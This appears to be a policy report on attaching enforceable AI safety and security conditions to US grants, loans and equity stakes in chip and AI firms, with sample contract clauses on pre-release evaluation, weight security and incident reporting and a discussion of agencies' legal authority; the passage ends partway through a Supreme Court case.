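# Grants, Loans and Equity as Ways to Attach Safety Conditions to Public AI Funding

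## How public money reaches AI and chip firms

Governments pay private firms to build semiconductor factories, design chips and develop artificial intelligence (AI), and they usually ask for something in return. The United States has provided this money through grants, loans and, increasingly since 2025, purchases of company shares. The agreement behind each payment can include a safety condition, which is a term that requires the firm to limit harm from its AI systems, for example by letting outsiders test a model before release. How effective such a term is depends a good deal on what the government still holds after it has paid.

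### The forms of support

A grant is money that the recipient (the firm that gets the public money, whatever its legal form) need not repay as long as it keeps to the terms. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* explains that the money is free in principle, though conditions and milestones often come with it. In return, the government holds the recipient's promise to keep to the terms. The government has some leverage to enforce that promise if the agreement includes a clawback, a right to recover money already paid when the recipient breaks a stated condition. It has more if it pays in instalments and has not yet paid the last one.

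The recipient of a government loan must repay it on a schedule. Until the loan is repaid, the government can hold the recipient to covenants, which are promises to do or not do certain things. With a loan guarantee, another lender provides the money and the government promises to cover the loss if the borrower fails to repay. The government bears that risk in return for whatever terms it obtained. A guarantee can appear to cost little until the borrower fails, as the solar manufacturer Solyndra did with a Department of Energy guarantee behind it.

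When the government buys shares in a company, it becomes a part-owner. In the simplest case, a 10% stake gives it a claim on 10% of the company's profits and assets. The terms of the deal determine whether it also gets a say over management. A passive stake, which comes with no board seat and little or no freedom to vote against management, gives it hardly any say.

A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, sometimes only if a stated event occurs. It gives the government no shares until the government uses that right. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests*, the Department of Defense has a warrant that gives it ten years to buy a further 3.75% of Trilogy Metals, a mining company, at one cent a share. Another portion of the warrant depends on the construction of a road towards the company's mines in Alaska. A warrant for an AI company could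 in principle depend on the company breaking a safety commitment instead. If the government then bought the shares, the existing shareholders would own a smaller percentage of the company.

Real deals mix these forms. In July 2025, the Pentagon bought $400 million of preferred stock in the rare-earth miner MP Materials, according to *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026). The stock pays a 7% dividend and converts into ordinary shares at $30.03 each. The Pentagon also received a warrant to buy about 11.2 million more shares at the same price. The package included debt and a commitment to buy all of the company's magnets for ten years above a price floor. Half of the deals the Council on Foreign Relations had tracked by spring 2026 included debt. Anyone drafting a condition can therefore often choose which part of the package to attach it to.

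### From the CHIPS Act to share stakes

Much of the US money for chip firms comes from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Congress passed it after the pandemic exposed how easily chip supplies could fail, when Taiwan made most of the world's advanced chips. Patterson and Mallaby, in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, put the subsidies at roughly $52 billion, plus an investment tax credit worth around $24 billion and further sums authorised for research. The Commerce Department awards its share of the money through agreements with individual firms, and the Act's "CHIPS guardrails" limit what those firms may do in or with countries of concern. The bill had support from both parties, but House Republicans who opposed it called it a blank check, and Senator Bernie Sanders voted against it because taxpayers would get no equity in return.

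Three years later a Republican administration began doing roughly what Sanders had wanted. In August 2025 the government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Much of that was CHIPS grant money that Washington had promised Intel but not yet paid, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). Accounts of the turn to equity tend to start with Intel, although the government had obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto listed decisions, in June 2025, and the MP Materials deal followed in July. But Intel was by far the largest deal, and it showed that an agency could turn a subsidy into ownership without a new appropriation.

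Since then, Commerce has usually required an equity stake in return for CHIPS research money. In May 2026 it signed nine letters of intent, worth $2.013 billion, with quantum computing firms (*Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies*, 2026). Seven more, worth $874 million, followed on 29 July for firms working on optical links, memory, packaging and other hardware for AI computing. Another four, worth $389 million, followed on 22 October. Under those four, the department takes "a minority, non-controlling, non-voting equity stake" in each company.

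No agency publishes a full list of the federal government's stakes in companies, and outside counts differ in what they include. The most recent figure is 41 companies, which Picchi (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The libertarian Cato Institute had counted 40 by late October. According to Cato's *Government Ownership Dashboard*, its count includes each company once, however many awards the company has. It covers warrants, convertible securities, the U.S. Steel golden share and pending deals, but excludes stakes confined to a single project or joint venture. It also excludes investments by the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), the federal development bank, because Congress expressly authorised the DFC in 2018 to hold minority equity.

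The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, counts deals and includes the DFC's. Its total in late October was 43, involving about $30 billion, a figure from the Wall Street Journal's reporting that 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026) relays. Writing for the Council three months earlier, on 30 July, Hillman (2026), in *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, listed 37 deals worth $27.6 billion: 24 at Commerce, seven at Defense, six at the DFC and two at Energy. (These add up to 39, presumably because some deals involve two agencies.)

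The dollar totals appear to mix money already paid with money that Commerce may pay, and shares the government owns with shares it expects to own. Four days before Hillman's update, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) counted 30 deals totaling $26.7 billion, 17 of them at Commerce. Hillman's update has seven more deals and $0.9 billion more, which almost exactly matches the seven letters of intent of 29 July. Those letters promised each firm "up to" a certain sum and still awaited final approval. The totals also show the sums committed rather than what the stakes are worth now. Intel alone accounts for about a third of the July total, and by Ehsan's calculation the government's Intel shares were worth $40.6 billion at the closing price on 27 October, more than the whole portfolio had cost.

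Most of these companies make chips, quantum computers or nuclear equipment, or mine the minerals that go into them. So far, the large AI developers have mainly been the subject of talks. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early discussions in July about public ownership of part of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. President Trump has also publicly mused about a stake in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

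### Safety conditions and security conditions

Most conditions on chip money have been security conditions, rather than the kind of safety condition described at the start. Security conditions protect technology or supply from theft, hostile states or sabotage. The CHIPS guardrails are the obvious example.

The line between security and safety conditions is not always clear. A requirement that an AI developer protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system, from theft is a security condition, even though a stolen model might cause the same harm that a safety condition is meant to prevent. A requirement that outsiders test the model before release is a safety condition. Keeping the two separate when drafting an agreement helps because compliance is checked differently. An inspector can check locks, networks and foreign contracts without examining what the model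 does in use.

Conditions on chip subsidies tend to focus on security because a chip factory does not release AI models, so a term about harm from the recipient's AI systems would have little to apply to. To cover models that other firms train on the chips, the government would have to make the recipient police its customers, which is a much larger demand.

On the public evidence, the recent awards for AI hardware have not changed this. In NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*, which announced the July letters, the only condition the department named for the $874 million was the equity stake, which it justified as a better return for the taxpayer. One of the seven firms, OBSIDIA Semiconductors, could receive up to $34 million to develop ways of identifying counterfeit and malicious components. Funding security research does not bind the firm to behave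 securely. The final awards may contain conditions that the press release left out. Commerce still had to complete due diligence before approving them, and a drafter who wants a safety term has a much better chance of getting it then than after the firm has been paid.

### Why a government might prefer a deal to a law

A government that wants AI firms to test their models could pass a law requiring it. Making testing a condition of funding has three attractions compared with a law, though the third is weaker than it looks.

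Deals can be made faster than laws. Commerce signed seven letters of intent in a single announcement, while Patterson, speaking in the summer of 2026, doubted that Congress would act in the short term even to give the equity stakes a legal framework. Deals can also be more specific. Legislators have to write rules for firms they have never dealt with, whereas the parties to a deal can name one plant, date or threshold. The Intel deal, for example, includes a warrant that the government can exercise only if Intel ceases to own at least 51% of its foundry business.

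A firm's consent to a government offer may not be very free, which weakens the argument that a firm that accepts a term in exchange for money is badly placed to object to it later. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quotes Intel board papers unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit. They say that a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and that the officer also received advice that "rejection will have consequences". Intel prepared these papers, and the full meeting notes remain under seal, so they give only one side's account of the pressure. Still, they make it hard to describe Intel as a willing partner. They also suggest that shareholders may go to court over a condition that their firm accepted under threat.

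Unlike a general law, which binds every firm that fits its description, a funding condition binds only the firms that take the money. This limit matters more for safety than for most purposes, since the developer with the most capable models may be the one that least needs a subsidy. Patterson thinks OpenAI has plenty of access to capital, but Mallaby thinks it is in financial trouble and wants the government's backing to reassure investors before it sells shares to the public. If Patterson is right, the government has little to bargain with when dealing with OpenAI.

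Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* compares two rival proposals for sharing the gains from AI. Sanders would require the top AI companies by law to pay a one-time 50% tax in stock, while Trump has discussed voluntary stakes. As Axios presents them, both proposals are about who gets the profits. Ownership brings a safety commitment only if the terms include one.

Equity, unlike a law, also gives a government a financial reason to go easy on the firm it is supposed to hold to a safety condition, because shareholders gain when the company grows. A 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion. CSIS raises the same worry about an owner that also regulates the wider industry, for instance through export controls. I think a cautious official could still use funding conditions where no law exists, but would consider them a poor substitute for a law across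 a whole industry.

### Five questions for any form of support

These forms of funding differ so much that a general verdict on "conditional funding" would not much help someone working on a draft agreement. Five questions help distinguish them.

1. Whom does the condition bind? The recipient that signs may be a subsidiary set up for one factory, while the parent company does the AI work. A promise from the subsidiary then says nothing about the models.

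2. What can the government see? Ownership does not guarantee an answer. The Intel stake came with no information rights, as Roytburg notes, and private companies such as xLight and Vulcan Elements make no public securities filings about theirs.

3. What can the government do about a breach? It might withhold the next payment, recover an earlier one, demand early repayment of a loan or veto a decision. The remedy also has to be one that officials would actually use. Few would bankrupt a national chipmaker over a late test report.

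4. How long does the power last? A borrower can usually escape its covenants by repaying the loan. A shareholder keeps its rights until it sells, and a warrant runs for a fixed term, five years in Intel's case and ten in Trilogy's. An AI developer may release several generations of model within any of these periods, or release the one that matters just after.

5. Who can waive the condition? A waiver is the funder's decision not to enforce a condition, or to release the recipient from it. It need not follow a breach, and it can arrive as part of a larger bargain. When Commerce took its shares in Intel, the two sides dropped the clawback and profit-sharing terms attached to $2.2 billion of earlier grant money.

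## Writing safety commitments that can be checked

If a recipient promises to "develop AI safely", an outsider could not prove that it broke the promise. The firm and the agency may disagree about what is safe, and a court would have no test for choosing between them. Public programmes use language like this. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mainly regulates large AI developers, but it also provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, whose planners must advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". That wording is fine as a statement of purpose, but it would be nearly useless in a funding agreement because almost any project would fit it.

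An enforceable safety clause must specify which companies it binds, which models or sites it covers, what the firm must do, who checks, by what date, and how the standard changes later. Drafters can take wording for much of this from three state laws: California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027; and Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The three laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so a large developer's lawyers will have seen the terms before.

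### The drafting choices

A drafter who wants to bind the parent company as well as the subsidiary that signs can borrow the word "affiliate" from the three laws, where it covers anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the named company. The parent also has to sign the contract or guarantee what the subsidiary does, because a contract, unlike a statute, does not bind a company that has not signed it. The definition still misses some firms that matter, such as a developer that only rents computers from the recipient and, usually, a partner with a minority stake.

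The state laws apply to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. An inspector who can see the firm's computing records can check that number. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, so a dangerous model may fall below a fixed threshold. Executive Order 14141, a federal order of January 2025 on AI data centres, instead referred to models that roughly match or surpass the state of the art when developers build them. That definition stays current as the field advances but is easier to dispute. A drafter can combine the two approaches by covering any model that passes the computing threshold and any model that the recipient presents to customers as its most capable. A contract definition should also allow outsiders to verify which developers it covers, and allow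 a developer to tell before it starts training whether it will be covered. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider both points when it reviews the law's definitions each year.

A safety clause can require an act, such as running a test, or a result, such as a model that will not help anyone build a biological weapon. The public wants the result, but an agency may be unable to prove that the firm failed to achieve it until someone is hurt. An act is much easier to prove, but a firm can perform it without making anything safer. A clause can combine the two by requiring a test and setting consequences based on what the test finds.

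Illinois has the most developed rules on who may check a developer's safety commitments. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor must also have experience with technical experts in frontier model safety. No US government yet licenses such auditors. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a bipartisan federal discussion draft would create a licensing system, and that Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. Until auditors are licensed, the funding agreement has to name acceptable evaluators or specify how the parties will choose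 them.

The state laws let a developer publish its safety report on the same day as the model, which leaves no time to act on the report before release. A funding clause should set the deadline a fixed number of days before release rather than on a calendar date, because release plans change.

Finally, the standard will become outdated. If the agreement freezes the version in force at signing, the recipient knows exactly what it must do, but by the third year that version may address the wrong attacks. If every new version applies automatically, whoever writes the standard can change the terms of the agreement. Letting the agency revise the technical annexes once a year, after notice and within a stated cost limit, reduces both problems. New York did something similar by statute. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the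 state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. California's department can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

### Outside evaluation before release

Consider a clause that many negotiators would find acceptable:

> The Recipient shall, as appropriate, engage third-party experts to assess the safety of its advanced models before release.

A firm could comply by hiring a consultancy for two days, giving it an early version of the model, and asking it to look for offensive language. The consultancy could report serious problems the night before the launch, and the firm could release the model anyway. The state laws would not prevent this. They require a developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to summarise how far outside evaluators took part. The developer may state that they took no part, unless its own published safety framework promised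 more.

A stricter version could read:

> At least 30 days before the Recipient or an Affiliate deploys a Covered Model, or begins to use one extensively inside the firm, the Recipient shall deliver to the Agency an Approved Evaluator's full report on every capability listed in Annex A. If the Evaluator finds that the model exceeds a threshold in Annex A, neither the Recipient nor any Affiliate shall deploy it or use it extensively inside the firm until the Evaluator confirms in writing that the safeguards prescribed for that threshold withstand its tests.

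An outsider can establish a breach of this clause from a few dated documents. The clause covers internal use because a developer may run a model across its own business for months before any customer sees it. It also leaves the evaluator to judge the model's capabilities, so the agency does not have to approve each release.

A firm could still get round the clause by submitting one version of the model and releasing another. The agreement should require a cryptographic hash of each version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the codes differ, the firm has to explain what it changed and may have to repeat the tests. The firm could also comply fully with the clause and still cause harm if Annex A leaves out a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

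### Model weights and RAND's security levels

A drafter can use a published scale to specify how well model weights must be protected. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND based partly on interviews with 32 experts, identifies 38 ways of stealing weights and defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
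|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

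At SL2 the firm keeps weights only on servers and submits to outside security reviews. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and a restricted software interface, so that even authorised staff cannot simply copy the files. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The speed limit works because the files are so large. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to move a two-terabyte model.

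A clause that says only "the Recipient shall maintain SL3" has a serious flaw. The definition turns on what a system can *probably* stop, and before a theft nobody can prove that a system falls short of it. RAND also warns that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The drafter has to turn the level into a list:

> From [date], the Recipient and its Affiliates shall keep every copy of every Covered Model's weights under all the controls in Annex B, which adapts RAND's 2024 SL3 benchmark. Once a year, an Approved Tester shall try to copy the weights, starting with an ordinary employee's access. The Recipient shall send the Tester's full report to the Agency within 14 days and repair every serious weakness within 60 days.

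Annex B will take real work to write. For example, one of RAND's SL3 measures is "very frequent" software updating, which an inspector can't check until someone replaces "very frequent" with a number of days. The words "every copy" are there because a firm can guard its main store well but forget a duplicate on a research machine. The annual attack should catch some weaknesses that a checklist misses.

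The purpose of the condition should determine the level. If the government is worried about hostile states, SL3 is too low, since RAND designed it around criminals and insiders. SL5 may be too much to ask of a single recipient. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach it. A future agreement could cite the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is now in its first revision.

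Even a good annex leaves two gaps. First, a weights clause doesn't protect the methods that produced the model, which an employee might pass on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a parallel set of five levels for protecting these methods. Second, the clause needs an exception for public models, because guarding the developer's own copy is pointless once the weights have been released to everyone. A recipient could use that exception to escape its security duties by publishing, so the agreement should treat publication as deployment and require the outside evaluation first.

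### Incident reports within a fixed time

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and in both states this period can start once the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. The starting point matters as much as the length of the deadline, because a firm can delay "discovery" by putting off its internal inquiry.

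The definition of an incident needs more attention than the deadline. In all three laws, unauthorised access to model weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied the weights and kept them for later, the developer would ordinarily have nothing to report under that heading. A funding clause can close the gap:

> The Recipient shall notify the Agency within 72 hours of learning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that an Incident has occurred. "Incident" includes any unauthorised access to, or copying of, the weights of a Covered Model, whether or not anyone has suffered harm. Every quarter a senior officer shall certify that the Recipient has reported every Incident, or that none occurred.

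The certificate is useful because it is hard to punish a firm for saying nothing. An officer who signs a false certificate has made a statement that investigators can later compare with the firm's logs. A firm could still keep poor logs and learn very little, so the clause works properly only alongside the monitoring controls in Annex B. The clause could also produce too many trivial reports for the agency to handle. The parties might agree to put minor incidents, such as an employee opening the wrong folder, in the quarterly certificate instead.

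### Evaluator access

An evaluator can only test what the firm provides. The Illinois law gives auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, but lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on its premises. The state receives a redacted audit report, even if it asks for the report itself. The audit examines only whether the developer met its legal duties and followed its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass while selling a dangerous model.

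A funding clause can ask for more:

> The Recipient shall give the Approved Evaluator at least 20 working days of access to the Recipient's own test results and to the version of the Covered Model that the Recipient intends to deploy, with and without its safety filters. The Recipient may require the Evaluator to work on the Recipient's premises and to keep trade secrets confidential. The Recipient may not restrict notes on test results or alter the Evaluator's report before the Agency receives it.

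Access without the filters lets the evaluator see what a user could obtain after defeating them. The fixed period stops a recipient from meeting the requirement on paper by granting access too late for useful testing. Recipients will probably object most to the unedited report, since it may describe trade secrets or working attacks. The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and a funder should offer similar confidentiality where the law permits. Without it, a firm has good reason to tell the evaluator as little as possible.

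### What a funding clause adds to the state laws

The state penalties are small for the companies they cover. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for later violations. The laws place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. An agency that can withhold a $50 million payment has much more influence.

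A funding clause can also apply to a recipient that earns less than $500 million, and it can take effect immediately, whereas the audits in Illinois don't start until 2028. The clause can also protect employees who report a breach of the agreement. The California and Illinois laws protect safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the statute, but a missed deadline under a federal contract would not necessarily count as either. New York's RAISE Act contains no such protection.

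SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a carelessly written federal funding agreement could weaken a duty that the recipient already had. Federal drafters should be able to avoid this by stating that the agreement adds to state duties and does not replace any of them.

### What public AI support has required

The US government came closest to a general set of such terms when it offered land. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025, told the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three federal sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. Companies had to pay all the costs, including fair market value for the land, and in return would get a site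 and faster permits.

The leases' security conditions were to require companies to follow technical standards for protecting their facilities and model weights, disclose their investors, and exclude any whom the departments rejected on national security grounds. The order also came close to setting a safety condition by requiring data centre owners or operators to sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models that developers built, ran or stored there.

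The security terms were better drafted than the evaluation term. Federal officials had to identify the standards, and for hardware on Defense Department sites the order called for regulations with penalties and a yearly review. The evaluation term had no deadline, no list of tests and no consequence for a bad result, so a firm could have complied by signing the memorandum and attending some meetings. It also bound the owner or operator of the building, but the order allowed a different company to do the work inside, so a developer that rented space might never have had to sign.

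The institute chosen as evaluator was part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, which now takes shares in many of the firms it funds. A similar arrangement today could put the tester and the shareholder in the same department, which would be hard to reconcile with the independence rule in Illinois.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, months before construction was due to begin, so it provides no evidence of how its terms would have worked. In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House objected to the order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). The revocation also removed the terms on model testing and the security of weights, which the White House document did not mention.

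The replacement order, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers more support than the earlier order and sets fewer conditions. Large data centre and chip projects may receive loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase commitments, with no requirement to test a model or protect its weights. Agencies could still add such terms to individual agreements, but a provision on environmental review may make them hesitate. Federal support can avoid this review if the agency lacks substantial control over how the recipient uses it, which the order presumes when the support is below half of the project's cost. A very intrusive condition might give a project's opponents an argument that the agency does have control.

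Federal policy on model testing has since relied on voluntary cooperation. An order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August for developers to engage with the government before release, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of AI models. An agency could still offer funding on terms that a firm chooses to accept, but a term that relies on an independent evaluator would be easier to defend than one that requires an official's approval. The agency could also require the recipient to take part in the voluntary framework. One reason to do so is that participants may face more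 probing questions about training data and the results of adversarial tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

Public computing programmes could attach conditions to computing time as well as cash. If lawmakers fund the work, CalCompute's planners must send the Legislature a report by 1 January 2027 that recommends how to decide which users and projects get support. The planners could use that report to replace the vague word "safe" with a set of duties for users. In the European Union, the AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A contract for time at one of the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are large computing centres with public backing, could make a breach of those duties a reason to suspend access, with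 little new wording.

### What to fix now and what to decide later

Mariana Mazzucato and Dani Rodrik, in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (2023), classify the conditions that governments attach to support for firms by what behaviour they target, whether their terms are fixed or negotiable, how the state shares risks and rewards, and how it monitors performance. The targeted behaviours include making products affordable, steering a firm's work towards a public goal, sharing profits, and reinvesting profits. In this scheme, the recent equity stakes are mostly a form of profit-sharing, and a safety condition is a way to steer a firm's work towards a public goal.

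Whether to fix a term or leave it open is the harder question, and incomplete-contract theory can help answer it. The economist Oliver Hart and his colleagues started from the observation that no contract can cover every future event, because the parties will fail to foresee some events or be unable to describe them in terms a court could verify. When such an event occurs, it matters who has the right to decide what happens. Hart called this the residual right of control and considered it the main thing that ownership provides.

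Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton applied the idea to finance in 1992. In their model, an entrepreneur with no money takes funds from an investor, and later someone has to choose what the firm does. The investor cares about money, while the entrepreneur also values private benefits such as reputation. No court can verify the state of the world, so the contract cannot tie the choice directly to it, but it can tie control to a signal that a court can observe. In some cases the best contract leaves the entrepreneur in charge after a good signal and transfers control to the investor after a bad one, much as a default shifts power to a lender.

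Aghion and Bolton's model can be applied to safety, but it needs to be extended to include harm to the public. Suppose that releasing an AI system now earns shareholders 10 and gives the founders prestige worth 5, whereas a six-month delay reduces these to 6 and 1. If the system is harmless, release is better, by 15 to 7. If it would do 40 in damage to the public, delay is better, by 7 to minus 25. The founders prefer release in both cases, as does an investor who looks only at the money. A government that behaves like an ordinary investor would make the same mistake, so control has to pass to someone whose job includes weighing damage to the public.

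The contract can require that a release stop when an evaluator's finding is above a threshold, as the sample clause on evaluation does. A requirement to delay "if the model is dangerous" would be less useful, because the parties will dispute whether it is. The evaluator's finding will sometimes be wrong, but an imperfect signal is more useful than an exact standard when a court can verify only the signal.

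This suggests dividing the commitments by how well they can be described today. At signing, the parties can fix a 72-hour deadline, the list of affiliates and the rule against editing an evaluator's report. Nobody can say now which capabilities will be dangerous in 2029, or what safeguards will be adequate for them. Those matters call for giving the agency a continuing right to decide, such as a power to revise Annex A or, at the strongest, a veto over release. Recipients will resist an open-ended right because it makes the cost of the deal uncertain, and they have a point. Limiting how often the agency may use the right, and how much each change may cost, would answer much of the objection.

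## Confirming the legal power to attach them

A US agency can spend money only in ways that Congress has authorised, so even a well-written safety condition may be unenforceable if the agency had no power to impose it. Before signing, the agency's lawyers need to find a statute that allows the form of support (a grant, a loan or a purchase of shares) and check that it also allows the condition. An authorised condition can still fail in court if it violates the recipient's constitutional rights, most likely its right to free speech.

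An agency can defend a condition most easily by explaining how it serves the programme's purpose. Protecting model weights at a subsidised data centre fits well into a programme meant to keep US technology out of hostile hands, but testing chatbots fits much less well into a subsidy for a chip factory. In *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), a proposal to rewrite the federal grant rules, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) complained that earlier awards carried "ideological terms and conditions with little connection to the core purpose". OMB was mainly objecting to diversity requirements, but a recipient could make the same complaint about a safety condition. It would help if the agreement opened by naming the statutory purpose that the condition serves.

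An agency that announces its safety condition before firms apply also avoids a dispute over adding conditions to grants already awarded. Inside Government Contracts' *Grants and Cooperative Agreements* describes one such dispute, *County of King v. Turner*, in which local governments challenged new conditions that the Trump administration had imposed on homelessness and transport grants. By that account, the decision raises questions about whether agencies have the authority to demand the certifications at issue.

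### What the ordinary grant rules provide

Federal agencies manage most grants under Part 200 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026), Part 200 is currently guidance that binds an agency's recipients only if the agency has adopted it in its own regulations. Agencies can also choose whether to apply it to for-profit firms. A drafter who wants these rules to apply to an AI developer should therefore write them into the funding agreement.

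Under Section 200.339, if a recipient breaks a term, the agency can first impose extra conditions, such as more frequent reports or payment only after the work is done. If that would not fix the problem, the agency can withhold payments until the recipient corrects it, refuse to cover the costs of the activity involved, or suspend or terminate the award. It can also start proceedings to bar the firm from federal awards, withhold further awards for the project, or use any other remedy the law allows. These last three remedies appear just above the termination rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 200.340 Termination* (2023).

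These remedies suit a grant that pays for the activity that breaches the condition. Suppose a grant pays for a building and the recipient releases an untested model. The agency could withhold the next payment, but it might find no costs to disallow, because the grant never paid for the model. Termination would stop future payments but would not automatically recover money the firm had already spent properly. To get that money back, the government would need to include a separate clawback clause in the agreement.

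Section 200.340 lets an agency terminate an award when the recipient breaks its terms. The agency can also terminate on other grounds set out in the award, including, where the law allows, that the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The 2023 version listed that last ground separately, but the current version (eCFR, *§ 200.340 Termination*) includes it among the grounds set out in the award. The agency must specify every termination provision "clearly and unambiguously", so a drafter should list a missed evaluation or a false incident certificate explicitly as grounds for termination.

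If an agency terminates an award early for a material breach, it must report this in SAM.gov, a federal database. It can do so only after the recipient has used up its chances to object or let 30 days pass without giving notice of an appeal. For a developer that also sells to the government, this record could matter more than losing the unpaid part of a small grant.

OMB's proposal would make it easier to terminate awards. An agency could end an award that "no longer advances agency priorities or the national interest", according to *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Akin's *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes* (2026) notes that agencies could also suspend any award for up to 90 days if they judged this to be in their best interest. These powers would let an agency act quickly if a model turned out to be dangerous in an unforeseen way. They would also let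 a new administration drop a project because it disliked the safety work. In addition, a recipient that fears sudden termination will ask for more money up front, which leaves the agency with less to withhold later.

Congress has stopped OMB from finalising the rule through 11 December 2026 (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses*, 2026). Some agencies are writing parts of it into their own policies anyway, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, a campaign page from AIBS, a biologists' association. An agreement signed this winter should state which version of Part 200 applies and whether later changes will bind the recipient.

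### Other transactions under the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act also lets the Commerce Department use "other transactions", federal agreements that are neither standard grants nor procurement contracts, on terms the Secretary of Commerce considers appropriate. The parties can therefore negotiate matters the grant rules would otherwise settle, such as audits, deadlines for correcting a breach, and appeals. This flexibility would suit the previous section's sample clauses on evaluation and weights, which have no equivalent in Part 200.

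The disadvantage of an other transaction is that the drafter can't count on Part 200 to fill gaps. If the agreement requires outside testing but provides no remedy, the agency may have to sue for breach of contract and prove its loss, which is hard when the harm from an untested model would fall on the public. The agreement should at least copy the remedies in section 200.339 and add a clawback.

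An agency using an other transaction is also still bound by the Constitution, and it must spend the money for the purposes Congress set. Conditions are easier to justify legally when Congress has already written them into law, as it did with the CHIPS guardrails. These cover a recipient's plants abroad, even though the public money pays for a factory in the United States, and Commerce doesn't have to infer that power from general words about appropriate terms. No comparable provision requires recipients to test AI models.

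### Conditions that reach beyond the funded project

The leading case on the constitutional limits is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2013. Congress had funded private groups to fight HIV/AIDS abroad on two conditions. The groups could not spend the money on promoting prostitution or sex trafficking, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing both. Several groups challenged the second condition. They feared that such a policy would make it harder to work with sex workers and would force the groups to censor their privately funded discussions.

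The Court struck down that condition six to two. A recipient that dislikes a condition can ordinarily refuse the money, and the government may decide which activities to fund. But the majority held that the government may not use funding to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme. The required policy did this because an organisation can't profess a belief while doing government work and then contradict it on its own time.

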